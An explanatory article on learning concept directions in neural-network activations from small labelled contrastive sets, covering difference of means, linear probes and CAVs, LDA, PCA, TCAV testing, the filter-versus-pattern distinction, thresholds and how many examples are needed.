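# Learning concept directions in neural networks from small labelled contrastive sets

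## What a concept direction is and how a small set of examples defines it

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list. The numbers a layer produces for an input are that input's activations, and they form a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept direction is a vector in that space along which inputs that show some human concept, such as urgency or stripes, differ from inputs that do not. Researchers fit these vectors to small labelled sets of examples, sometimes fewer than a hundred, and use them to score new inputs, to test whether a network relies on the concept, or to change its behaviour. Small sets are attractive because a conventional classifier for a specialist concept can need thousands of examples that an expert has labelled by hand.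 The practical question is when a few dozen are enough.

### From a handful of texts to a score

In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how urgent a cancer patient's query is before an AI assistant answers it. One of the networks they tried is an embedder, a language model that outputs one vector per text instead of generating more text. The vector has 4,096 entries, and none is labelled "urgency".

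Suppose a nurse writes five queries that express urgency ("My face is swollen and I can't breathe") and five that do not ("Where do I park?"). The embedder turns each query into a vector. We average the five urgent vectors entry by entry, do the same for the other five, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, again 4,096 numbers long, is the difference of means, about the simplest concept direction there is. To score a new query, we take the dot product of its vector and the direction, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The score grows as the query's activations lie further along the direction. We can then flag queries that score above a threshold as urgent, without changing the embedder.

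A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer holds a separate vector for each token. Anyone fitting a direction must therefore choose a layer and a token, and the choice can greatly affect how well the direction works. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) extracted directions for 512 concepts from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, and tried to push its answers toward each concept. They used the same labelled examples at every token position they tested. About 75% of the fears worked when they read the activations at the marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn, but only about 10% worked when they read them two tokens later. Moods worked better at the later token, where the success rate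 rose from 73% to 99%.

### The linear assumption

Subtracting averages makes sense only if urgency shifts the activations by roughly the same vector whatever else a text is about. The general form of this idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, and many papers now assume it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, compared with two in 2022. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do.

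The strong version has known counterexamples. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, so a direction pointing at Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, and no direction puts all seven days in order. Numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. A difference of means could do even worse on a concept encoded as distance from a centre, as token position is in one type of recurrent network, because the near and far examples can have the same average, which makes the difference zero.

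There are still reasons to expect directions. Networks compute largely by multiplying vectors by fixed matrices and adding constants, and features that lie along straight lines pass through these steps with little distortion. Many networks also rescale their activations at regular points, which favours information stored in a vector's direction over information stored in its length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives both reasons and cites many experiments that found usable directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but still calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for this kind of model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can hold, with each still readable by a linear rule, can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so lack of room is not the obstacle.

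That leaves the weak version, which is hard to refute because anyone can reply that a counterexample was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim is definite only when it is about a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes (small classifiers that researchers train on a frozen network's activations) told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% once the experimenters relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Anyone who writes a small set of examples runs the same risk, because a natural human description of a concept may differ from the network's.

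Several directions may capture a concept that one direction cannot. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) fit a nonlinear predictor to the activations and extract the few directions that most affect its output. They report using as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. However, a poor score along a single direction does not by itself show that the concept is curved or spread out. Řeháček and colleagues also tried to measure how emotionally loaded the topic of a query is. Agreement with the oncologists' grades, where 1 is perfect, was 0.49 for a single direction, 0.58 for a more flexible linear classifier, and no better for a nonlinear one. They attribute the low agreement to the examples, which they could not match by topic for this concept, and leave open whether a good direction exists.

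### Where the method came from

The first well-known concept directions came from word embeddings. A word embedding gives each word a vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. By 2013 researchers had noticed that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used such differences to locate gender in a 300-dimensional embedding of Google News text. A single pair of words was unreliable, because "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, so they took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten difference vectors. To test the she–he pair alone, they projected the names of occupations onto its axis and compared the results with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation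 is. The rank correlation was 0.51, so the projections only partly matched the ratings.

Later papers examined how much such a direction captures. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) built a gender direction from unpaired lists of first names. Its dot product with the direction from matched words was 0.809, where 1 would mean that the two coincide. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) argues that word frequency interferes with the gender direction. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) argues that deleting every neutral word's component along the gender direction hides the bias without removing it. A direction can therefore measure a concept fairly well while capturing only part of what the network has stored about it.

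Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations at each layer of a deep network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block. The labels were the classes the network already had to predict, so they were plentiful. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many input features can memorise its training data. This is much more likely with thousands of features and only a few dozen examples.

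Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, reduced the number of labels needed to what one person can collect. The user gathers pictures of a concept, which need not be one of the labels the network was trained to predict. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's activations for these pictures from its activations for random pictures. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that the "arms" concept mattered more to a network's recognition of dumbbells than the other concepts tried.

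With language models, researchers could write contrasting examples instead of having to find them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) completed each yes-no question with both answers and looked for a direction that separates the true completion from the false one. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to honesty, emotion, power-seeking and other concepts, and reported that sets of 5 to 128 examples typically suffice.

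### Choosing the negatives

A contrastive set consists of positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which do not. Choosing the negatives carefully matters at least as much as choosing the positives, because a difference of means includes every average difference between the two groups.

Random negatives are the easiest to collect, and the original CAV method uses them. Their weakness is that striped objects differ from random photographs in many ways besides stripes. When Kim and colleagues used a CAV fitted to pictures of "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the CEO examples contained suits and ties. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields some vector. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any ten points, however they are labelled, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that the vector represents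 a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore refit each CAV, typically 500 times, against fresh random negatives, and keep only the concepts whose results stay consistent across the refits.

The negative examples can instead show a rival or opposite concept, such as dotted and meshed textures for stripes, calm messages for urgency, or lies for honesty. The direction then leaves out whatever all textures have in common, and it can capture finer distinctions, like brown hair versus black. However, it measures only where an input falls between the two groups, so a plain white wall has no clear place on an axis from dots to stripes.

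In a matched pair, such as "she" and "he", the positive and negative examples are as similar as the person writing them can make them, except for the concept. The direction is then the average of the differences within pairs. Zou and colleagues found that pairing can give better directions when the two members share everything but the target concept.

With a language model, one can produce examples that differ almost only in the concept by running the same question under two contrasting prompts, such as an instruction to answer honestly and an instruction to lie. Davarmanesh and colleagues use a looser form. They take 400 general statements, put a line such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" in front of half of them, and leave the other half plain. This method scales to hundreds of concepts with almost no labour. But every positive example also contains an extra instruction,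 so the direction may partly represent the presence of an instruction as well as the concept.

Changing only the ending of a text has the same problem on a smaller scale. Burns and colleagues constructed pairs in which one text is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and this second difference is far easier to find. They remove it by subtracting the average "Yes" vector from the vector of each "Yes" text, and the average "No" vector from the vector of each "No" text, so that the two groups no longer form separate clusters. The difference between true and false remains after the subtraction because "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

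### How a confound gets in

A confound is a property, such as topic or length, that differs between the positives and the negatives and that the direction captures instead of the concept. For example, in an invented network with only two activations, the first is 1 for urgent texts and 0 for the rest, and the second is 3 for medical texts and 0 for the rest. Topic changes the activations more than urgency does, as it tends to in embedding models, which are usually trained to group texts by subject.

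Now let every urgent example be a medical emergency, at (1, 3), and every calm example be a question about parking or opening hours, at (0, 0). The difference of means is (1, 3), which points mostly toward medicine. With matched pairs, a query about a swollen face that stops the patient breathing goes with one about slight puffiness that has already gone, and the difference is (1, 3) minus (0, 3), or (1, 0). The topic cancels. The scores of four new texts follow from the dot product:

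| New text | Activations | Score, confounded set | Score, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My throat is closing after the infusion" | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| "What does this tumour marker mean?" | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 |
| "The kitchen is on fire" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| "Where do I park?" | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The confounded direction scores a calm question about a tumour marker as far more urgent than a text about a house fire. It would still pass any test whose examples came from the same source as the training set, because all the urgent texts in that source are medical. Adding more examples of the same kind would only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

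Matching removes the confounds that the person writing the pairs has thought of, but others can remain. If every urgent version is also shorter, or ends in an exclamation mark, that difference adds up across the pairs just as urgency does. Řeháček and colleagues list length, register and the style of machine-written text among these risks, and they told the language model that wrote their urgent variants to keep the length and register of the original. They also put each topic in either the training or the test data, never both, so that a probe could not score well by recognising topics from training. Such precautions matter in practice. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), for example, a nearly perfect honesty probe did little better than guessing when the questions were paraphrases of the originals.

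### Who supplies the labels

The user of a CAV chooses the examples, so the thirty pictures they gather of "arms" define what "arms" means. Specialist concepts require experts, but the experts need not label the training set. In the oncology project, doctors helped define the grades of urgency and graded 200 test queries, with two doctors grading each query. The researchers had 79,658 real queries but found only 28 of the highest medical urgency and 2 of the highest psychological urgency, and they reserved all of these for evaluation. They therefore had one language model rewrite ordinary queries as urgent ones. A second model, which did not know the intended grade, checked the results and confirmed 94% of the medical rewrites. The researchers used 427 urgent texts to define the direction for medical urgency, and 79% of these had a matched calm text.

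A few model-generated examples can also define a direction. Zou and colleagues fitted a truthfulness direction to five question-and-answer examples that a Llama 2 chat model had generated, and used five more to choose the layer and the sign. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, selecting answers with this direction gave 60.6% accuracy on average across three model sizes. A direction fitted to fifty exam questions gave 56.8%, so the number of examples was evidently not what limited accuracy in either case.

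### Three uses, and the price of each

The first use of a concept direction is reading, which means taking its dot product with a new input's activations and treating the result as a score. This shows that the layer contains information about the concept, which may be enough for a monitor or a triage tool, but not that the network uses that information. Lee and colleagues complain that papers often conflate the two claims.

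Kim and colleagues test the second claim, that the network relies on the concept, with the TCAV score. For stripes and zebras, this is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along the "stripes" CAV would raise the network's score for "zebra". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade had a high TCAV score for the mild grade. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell it to give that sign less weight.

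Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the network runs and then examining the output. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats reading a concept and steering it as two steps of a single method. However, Zou and colleagues caution that a vector that works well for reading a concept may not control it.

All three uses need much less labelling and computation than a full classifier. At half a minute per text, an expert labels forty texts in twenty minutes and ten thousand in 83 hours, and many projects want a second expert to catch mistakes. Computing a difference of means over 4,096 activations then takes one pass of the network per example and a subtraction, whereas training a full classifier may involve adjusting millions of weights. A direction needs so little because it only picks out a distinction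 that the network already learned to represent in training. A classifier with enough labels can learn a distinction that the network doesn't represent, but no choice of forty examples will produce a direction for it. Labels are also still needed to check the result, and these can be unreliable. The two oncologists who graded the 200 test queries had an agreement of only 0.78 on medical urgency, so even a careful check of a direction leaves some uncertainty.

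## How a direction is computed from labelled activations

Every method of fitting a direction starts from a table with one row per labelled example and one column per activation. For example, twenty urgent and twenty calm messages, run through an embedder with 4,096 outputs, give 40 rows and 4,096 columns. The method turns this table into a single vector. Methods can return quite different vectors because some describe how the concept changes the activations and others maximise the separation between the two groups.

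Let a be the activations of one example, μ₊ and μ₋ the mean activations of the positives and the negatives, and w the direction.

### Subtracting the means

The difference of means is

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Taking the difference between the two group means needs no matched pairs, allows groups of unequal size and has no settings to tune. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) draws the vector to the mean of the positives from the mean of all the examples, rather than from the mean of the negatives. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so the direction is the same.

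The computation takes little more than one addition per cell of the table, which helps when a test refits the direction hundreds of times on a large layer. The last convolutional layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations, and some newer networks have layers with more than a million. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured an average 46-fold speed-up over the classifier that CAV users usually train.

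### Training a linear classifier

A linear classifier gives each example the score w·a + b and predicts that the concept is present when the score is above zero. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two predictions, which makes it a CAV in the original sense. Training finds the w and b that minimise an average loss over the examples plus a penalty on the size of w. If t is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, the two most common losses are:

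- logistic regression: log(1 + exp(−t(w·a + b)))
- support vector machine (SVM): max(0, 1 − t(w·a + b))

The logistic loss shrinks as an example moves further onto its correct side but never reaches zero, so every example has some influence on w. The SVM loss is zero once an example is past a margin on its correct side, so only the examples at or inside that margin, called support vectors, determine the boundary.

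The L2 or ridge penalty is λ times the length of w (or its square), where λ is a number the user sets. The L1 or lasso penalty replaces the length with the sum of the absolute values of w's entries, which pushes many entries to exactly zero. According to *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), most CAVs come from an SVM with an L2 penalty.

With 40 examples and 4,096 activations, logistic regression needs a penalty. Some boundary will separate the examples perfectly, and doubling w and b then lowers the loss on every example, so there is no best w. The size of λ also affects the direction of w, so two people who fit a logistic probe to the same 40 messages can get different directions if they choose different values of λ. When λ is very large, w stays close to zero, all the examples in a group have nearly equal influence, and w lines up with the difference of means.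 As λ shrinks, the examples nearest the boundary have more influence.

### Correcting for correlated activations

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the difference of means and adjusts it for the way activations vary together:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. It records how much each activation varies among examples with the same label, and how strongly each pair of activations varies together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which examples vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. If both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no linear score separates them better.

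The within-group covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate from a small set of examples. For 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but forty examples in two groups provide at most 38 independent deviations from their group means, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant to its diagonal. The larger the constant, the closer the resulting direction is to the difference of means.

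Schmalwasser and colleagues work out when different methods give the same direction. LDA and the difference of means do so if both groups of activations are Gaussian, equally large and spread equally in all directions. An SVM gives the same direction as LDA computed on the support vectors alone, and in very high dimensions most examples are support vectors. They concede that these assumptions are strong. Activations in real networks are usually correlated, and the methods then give different directions.

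### Filter and pattern

A simple example is a network with only two activations. Within each group, the activations are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The concept raises the first activation by 1 and does not change the second.

The difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly what the concept does. To see how well it detects the concept, we need the gap between the two groups' average scores and the standard deviation of the scores within a group. For Gaussian scores,

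AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Along (1, 0) the gap and the standard deviation are both 1, so the AUROC is Φ(0.71), or about 0.76.

For LDA, the inverse covariance matrix has rows proportional to (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), so the score is the first activation minus 0.8 times the second. The gap is still 1 because the concept does not change the second activation, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the standard deviation to 0.6. The AUROC rises to Φ(1.18), or about 0.88, although the LDA direction is about 39 degrees from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

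The second activation works like a second microphone that picks up only the hum of a room. Subtracting its signal makes a speaker on the first microphone easier to hear. Similarly, the weight of −0.8 on the second activation cancels noise and does not mean that the concept changes that activation. The direction that better detects the concept is therefore a less accurate description of what the concept changes.

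In 2014, Haufe and colleagues distinguished patterns from filters for brain recordings, where people had been reading a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. The difference of means is a pattern, which is how much each activation changes, on average, when the concept appears. We can find a pattern by predicting each activation separately from the label, and Pahde and colleagues prove that for two groups the slopes are the difference of means. The LDA direction is a filter, which comes from the reverse regression. This predicts the label from all the activations at once, so each weight depends on what the other activations contribute. Logistic regression and SVMs also produce filters, unless the regularization penalty is very strong.

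*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation from a simple model. In this model, an activation vector is the concept's strength times a fixed direction v, plus other concepts and noise. The pattern is then v, and the filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹v. The two point in the same direction when the noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance in every direction.

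The derivation assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the contrastive set. If every urgent example is also medical, the difference of means combines urgency with medical content, as in the parking example above. LDA cannot separate the two either, because they always occur together in the set. "Pattern" therefore means the average change between the two collected groups, which may differ from the change due to the concept.

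### The main axis of the pair differences

Zou and colleagues' method for reading concepts uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. It takes a positive and a negative example for each pair i and forms

dᵢ = sᵢ(aᵢ₊ − aᵢ₋), where sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

The direction is the first principal component of these differences. PCA first subtracts the average, which would remove the shift that all the pairs share if the signs were not random. Random signs make half of the differences point one way and half the other, so the shared shift becomes a source of variation that PCA can find. PCA doesn't determine which end of the axis is positive, so a few labels are still needed to decide that.

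PCA finds the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation among the differences. Well-matched pairs help because whatever the two examples share cancels. If we pair positives and negatives at random in the two-activation network, the noise in the differences has twice the covariance of the noise in single examples. The first component is then proportional to (1, 0.74), which tilts toward the shared noise, the opposite of what the filter does.

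| Method | Direction | Angle from the concept's shift | AUROC | Best AUROC of a new linear probe after deleting the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| LDA | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| PCA, random pairs | (1, 0.74) | 36°, on the other side | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The last column shows why the difference between the filter and the pattern matters in practice. To delete a direction, we remove each example's component along it. Deleting the filter disables the best detector, but a new probe can still find the concept. Fel and colleagues prove the general result that removing one direction erases all the linearly readable information about a concept only if that direction is the pattern. The difference also matters for steering, because adding the filter lowers the second activation, which the concept itself never does.

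Fel and colleagues also place the three methods on one scale. For a direction w of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation between the scores and the labels, and let V be the variance of the scores. The direction that maximises R² × V^γ is the LDA direction when γ is 0 and the difference of means when γ is 1. As γ grows, it approaches the first principal component of the activations themselves. They tested different values of γ on an image classifier whose training photographs always showed water birds over water and land birds over land. When they penalised the classifier for relying on the background direction, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was only about 61–63% at the LDA end. It rose quickly as γ increased, then levelled off for γ between 1 and 2. The difference of means therefore worked well, though a γ of about 1.5 did slightly better with one type of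 classifier.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

All these methods score an input by a weighted sum of its activations. Beaglehole and colleagues instead use a nonlinear predictor, the Recursive Feature Machine, which alternates between two steps.

The first step is kernel ridge regression. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two activation vectors, here

K(a, a′) = exp(−√((a − a′)ᵀM(a − a′)) / L)

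The matrix M sets how much each direction counts toward the distance between the vectors. It starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The bandwidth L controls how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, f(a) = Σᵢ αᵢK(a, aᵢ). The weights are α = (K + λI)⁻¹y. Here K is now the table of similarities among the training examples, I is the identity matrix, and y holds the labels, 1 or 0.

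The second step computes the average gradient outer product. At each training example, the gradient of f is a vector pointing in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The outer product of this vector with itself is a square matrix, and the average of these matrices over all the examples becomes the new M. In the next round, the distance gives more weight to directions that strongly affected the prediction and almost none to those that did not affect it.

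Beaglehole and colleagues run eight rounds on each layer. The concept direction is the top eigenvector of the final M, the axis along which the prediction changes most in the mean-square sense. They choose its sign so that the scores correlate positively with the labels. When one direction is not enough, they keep more, up to six for a task with six categories.

If f were linear, its gradient would be the same vector at every example, and the top eigenvector would be that vector. The Recursive Feature Machine therefore generalises the filter, and no part of the algorithm biases the result towards the pattern. Its practical advantages are that it needs no pairs and accepts graded labels, such as star ratings, whereas the difference of means and PCA on pairs need two groups.

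No direction can represent some concepts, such as the distance from a centre in the first section. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) proposed using a concept region for these instead. A kernel classifier learns a curved boundary around the part of activation space where the positive examples lie, and an input shows the concept if its activations fall inside. A region can detect a concept, but it gives no single vector to add to the activations.

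### Testing whether a class depends on the concept

A fitted direction shows where the concept is readable. The TCAV procedure of Kim and colleagues then tests whether one of the network's outputs responds to it. For stripes and zebras it runs as follows:

1. Collect pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, and record the activations of both at the chosen layer. In an image network this means flattening the layer's grid, width by height by channels, into one long vector. Train a linear classifier and scale its w to length 1. This is the CAV, v.
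2. For each zebra picture, compute the gradient of the network's zebra score with respect to the activations at that layer, and take its dot product with v. The result is the directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra score changes for a very small step along v.
3. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
4. Repeat everything with a fresh set of random pictures, typically 500 times, to obtain 500 TCAV scores.
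5. Run a two-sided t-test of whether the mean of these scores differs from 0.5. Kim and colleagues halve the usual significance threshold to allow for testing two hypotheses (a Bonferroni correction), and they report only the CAVs that pass.

A score well above 0.5 means moving toward stripes usually raises the zebra score, and a score well below 0.5 means it usually lowers it. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the zebra score by a trivial amount in every picture gets the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that accounts for magnitude.

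Step 1 produces a filter, but step 2 requires a pattern. In the two-activation network, suppose a class's score equals the second activation. The concept never changes that activation, so the class score does not depend on the concept. But the derivative along the filter is −0.8 for every input, so the TCAV score is 0, which looks like a strong negative influence. The derivative along the pattern is correctly zero. Pahde and colleagues obtain the same result with a toy classifier built to be insensitive to the concept. The sensitivity they measure with an SVM direction depends on the angle of the noise, while the difference of means correctly gives zero at every angle.

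The significance test does not detect this error, because the filter is wrong in the same way in all 500 runs. It also does not account for chance in the choice of positives, since every run reuses the same pictures of stripes. Suppose we fit the pattern in the same example, with equally many positives and negatives, and the positives' average second activation happens to be one standard error too high. The derivative is then positive in about 84% of the runs. With 500 runs, the t-test result would be highly significant, although the true effect is zero. Drawing new positives for each run as well would reveal the problem, but it requires more labelled examples.

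### Choosing the layer and the token

All of these methods require first choosing which activations to record. In image networks, early layers tend to represent colours and edges, and later ones more abstract concepts. In language models, researchers often choose a layer by hand or keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out examples. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) choose by accuracy in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*. Each layer also has several sets of activations, such as the running vector that successive layers add to, a rescaled copy of it, or the outputs of separate attention heads. Von Rütte and colleagues use the rescaled copy because it gave marginally higher accuracy in early experiments.

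Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy is risky with few labels. On twenty held-out examples, a probe that is no better than chance averages 50% with a standard deviation of 11 points. The best of 32 such probes would average over 70% if their errors were independent. Probes on neighbouring layers make correlated errors, which reduces the effect, but the winning layer's score is still too high unless it is measured on examples that weren't used to choose the layer.

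Beaglehole and colleagues fit directions at every layer and train a second predictor on all the resulting scores, so they don't have to select a layer. This requires more labels, because they train the second predictor on held-out examples.

The choice of token can matter just as much. As the first section described, fears and moods worked best at different tokens in the experiments of Davarmanesh and colleagues. Over all the kinds of concept they tested, average steering success ranged from 27% to 61%, depending only on which of the last four prompt tokens they used. They then chose a token separately at each layer using the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. Picking the token that attended most to the instruction at the start of each positive example raised average success to 78%. This rule needs no extra labels, but it works only when the positives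 share an instruction that the negatives lack.

Von Rütte and colleagues instead use the first 16 tokens of the assistant's reply and treat each token as a separate example with the label of the whole reply. Their 384 training conversations supply up to 6,144 rows, but these are far from independent, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent examples would. Using more tokens had little effect on the difference of means but lowered the accuracy of PCA. The researchers suggest that this is because the concept is less likely to be the largest source of variation when the tokens are more varied. The best tokens to use also depend on the concept. For example, a refusal is usually apparent from the first words of the reply.

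### Scaling the activations

Some activations have much larger values than others. Scaling up an activation increases its entry in the pattern but decreases its weight in the filter. Suppose we multiply the first activation in the example by 10. The concept now shifts it by 10, and the pattern still points along it. The filter gives the same scores with a tenth of its former weight on that activation, so it becomes proportional to (0.1, −0.8). Its AUROC is still 0.88, but it now lies 83 degrees from the direction in which the concept shifts the activations. Pahde and colleagues prove this inverse scaling for logistic regression without a penalty, and note that CAV users often don't rescale their features.

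Rescaling activations can also make the difference of means a worse detector. If two uncorrelated activations each have variance 1 and differ by 1 in mean between the classes, the AUROC is 0.84. Multiplying one of them by 10 makes it dominate the score and lowers the AUROC to 0.76, roughly what that activation achieves alone. Dividing every activation by its standard deviation before fitting prevents this. To return to the original units, we divide each entry of a filter by that activation's standard deviation but multiply each entry of a pattern by it, and confusing the two conversions gives the wrong steering vector.

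Von Rütte and colleagues use a different correction, dividing each example's whole activation vector by its length. This stops a few unusually long vectors from dominating the means, and it slightly improved detection in their experiments.

### Setting a threshold

A direction only ranks inputs, so a monitor also needs a threshold to classify them. The simplest threshold is the midpoint between the mean scores of the two groups. Schmalwasser and colleagues use the mean of all the examples, which equals the midpoint when the groups are the same size. With ten positives and ninety negatives, however, the overall mean is only a tenth of the way from the negative mean to the positive mean, so nearly half of the negatives may score above it. Von Rütte and colleagues keep the direction from the difference of means or PCA fixed and fit the threshold by logistic regression, which leaves few parameters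 to estimate.

All three thresholds depend on the mix of examples in the labelled set, which is often half positive, while the concept may be rare in use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incoming messages are urgent and the filter scores them as it did in the example. The midpoint threshold catches about eight of the ten but also flags about 200 calm messages. A hospital that can review only about 20 false alarms would have to raise the threshold, and would then catch only three or four of the urgent messages. It can find that threshold by scoring unlabelled incoming messages, because nearly all of them are calm.

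### Settings when no example can be spared

Researchers usually choose λ, a bandwidth or a layer by comparing the options on held-out labelled examples. Beaglehole and colleagues hold out a fifth of the training set, up to 256 examples, and search six bandwidths and five values of λ. With 64 prompts, this leaves 13 for choosing among 30 combinations. Each of those 13 prompts changes the measured accuracy by almost eight percentage points, so several combinations are likely to tie, and the choice among them may come down to chance.

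Cross-validation uses the labels more fully by leaving out one example, fitting on the rest, scoring the example left out, and repeating this for every example. Both members of a matched pair must be left out together, because otherwise the training data contain a nearly identical text with the opposite label, which makes the left-out example look harder to classify than it is.

The difference of means avoids most of this, since it has no λ or bandwidth to tune and can use every example for fitting. One still has to choose the layer and token, but can do so in advance, for instance by using those that worked on the same network for a similar concept with plentiful labels. A well-tuned filter could be more accurate. In the two-activation example it raised AUROC by 0.12, but only because the covariance was known exactly, and a few dozen examples are too few to determine the covariance of thousands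 of activations exactly.

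## What theory says about the number of examples needed

Theory explains why a direction's perfect fit to a few dozen examples is no evidence that it captures the concept, and why one learned from so few examples can still work well on new inputs.

### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

Suppose we have n examples with d activations each, and we give every example a label t of +1 or −1. A linear classifier reproduces the labels exactly if its w and b satisfy

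w·aᵢ + b = tᵢ for every example i

These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on one line, no four in one plane, and so on), a solution exists for any labels. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate a hundred such examples under any of their 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, whether the labels mark "urgent versus calm" or come from coin flips. Even with 8,194 examples, twice d + 1, half of all labellings are separable.

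The equations also leave w largely undetermined, because a hundred equations in 4,097 unknowns have a 3,997-dimensional family of solutions. Which solution results depends on the penalty and the training procedure.

We therefore need examples that played no part in the fitting, and a few are enough to rule out guessing. A guesser gets 20 out of 20 right about once in a million tries. But 20 out of 20 doesn't establish high accuracy, since a direction that is right 86% of the time would also get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

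Held-out scores can still be misleading if the held-out examples share material with the training set. For example, a probe for parts of speech can memorise that "table" is a noun and then score well on new sentences that contain "table". Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, correct for this with a control task. They train a second probe on the same inputs after giving each word a random label, and subtract its held-out score from the real probe's. For a small contrastive set, we can similarly shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and see how high the held-out score gets by chance.

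### How close the estimate comes to the true difference

The difference of means has only one solution, but that solution is an estimate. Let δ be the true difference between the class means and ŵ the difference we compute from the sample. Then

ŵ = δ + ε

where ε is the sampling error. Let D be the squared length of δ, and let V be the total within-class variance, the sum of the variances of all the activations. Averaging n examples divides the variance by n, and the errors of the two means are independent. The expected squared length of ε is therefore V(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives.

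In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. So ε·δ is close to zero, and by Pythagoras the squared length of ŵ is about D + V(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). The squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is then

cos² ≈ D / (D + V(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

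The formula assumes that the examples are independent, that both classes have the same total variance, and that many directions share this variance. If a few directions dominate, the cosine will vary a lot from sample to sample. The formula also treats δ as the target, even if δ includes a confound.

As an illustration, let D = 4 and V = 100. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements from a network.

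| Contrastive set | Expected squared error | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 positives, 10 negatives | 20 | 0.41 |
| 10 positives, 1,000 negatives | 10.1 | 0.53 |
| 100 positives, 100 negatives | 2 | 0.82 |
| 10 matched pairs, correlation 0.5 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 10 matched pairs, correlation 0.9 | 2 | 0.82 |

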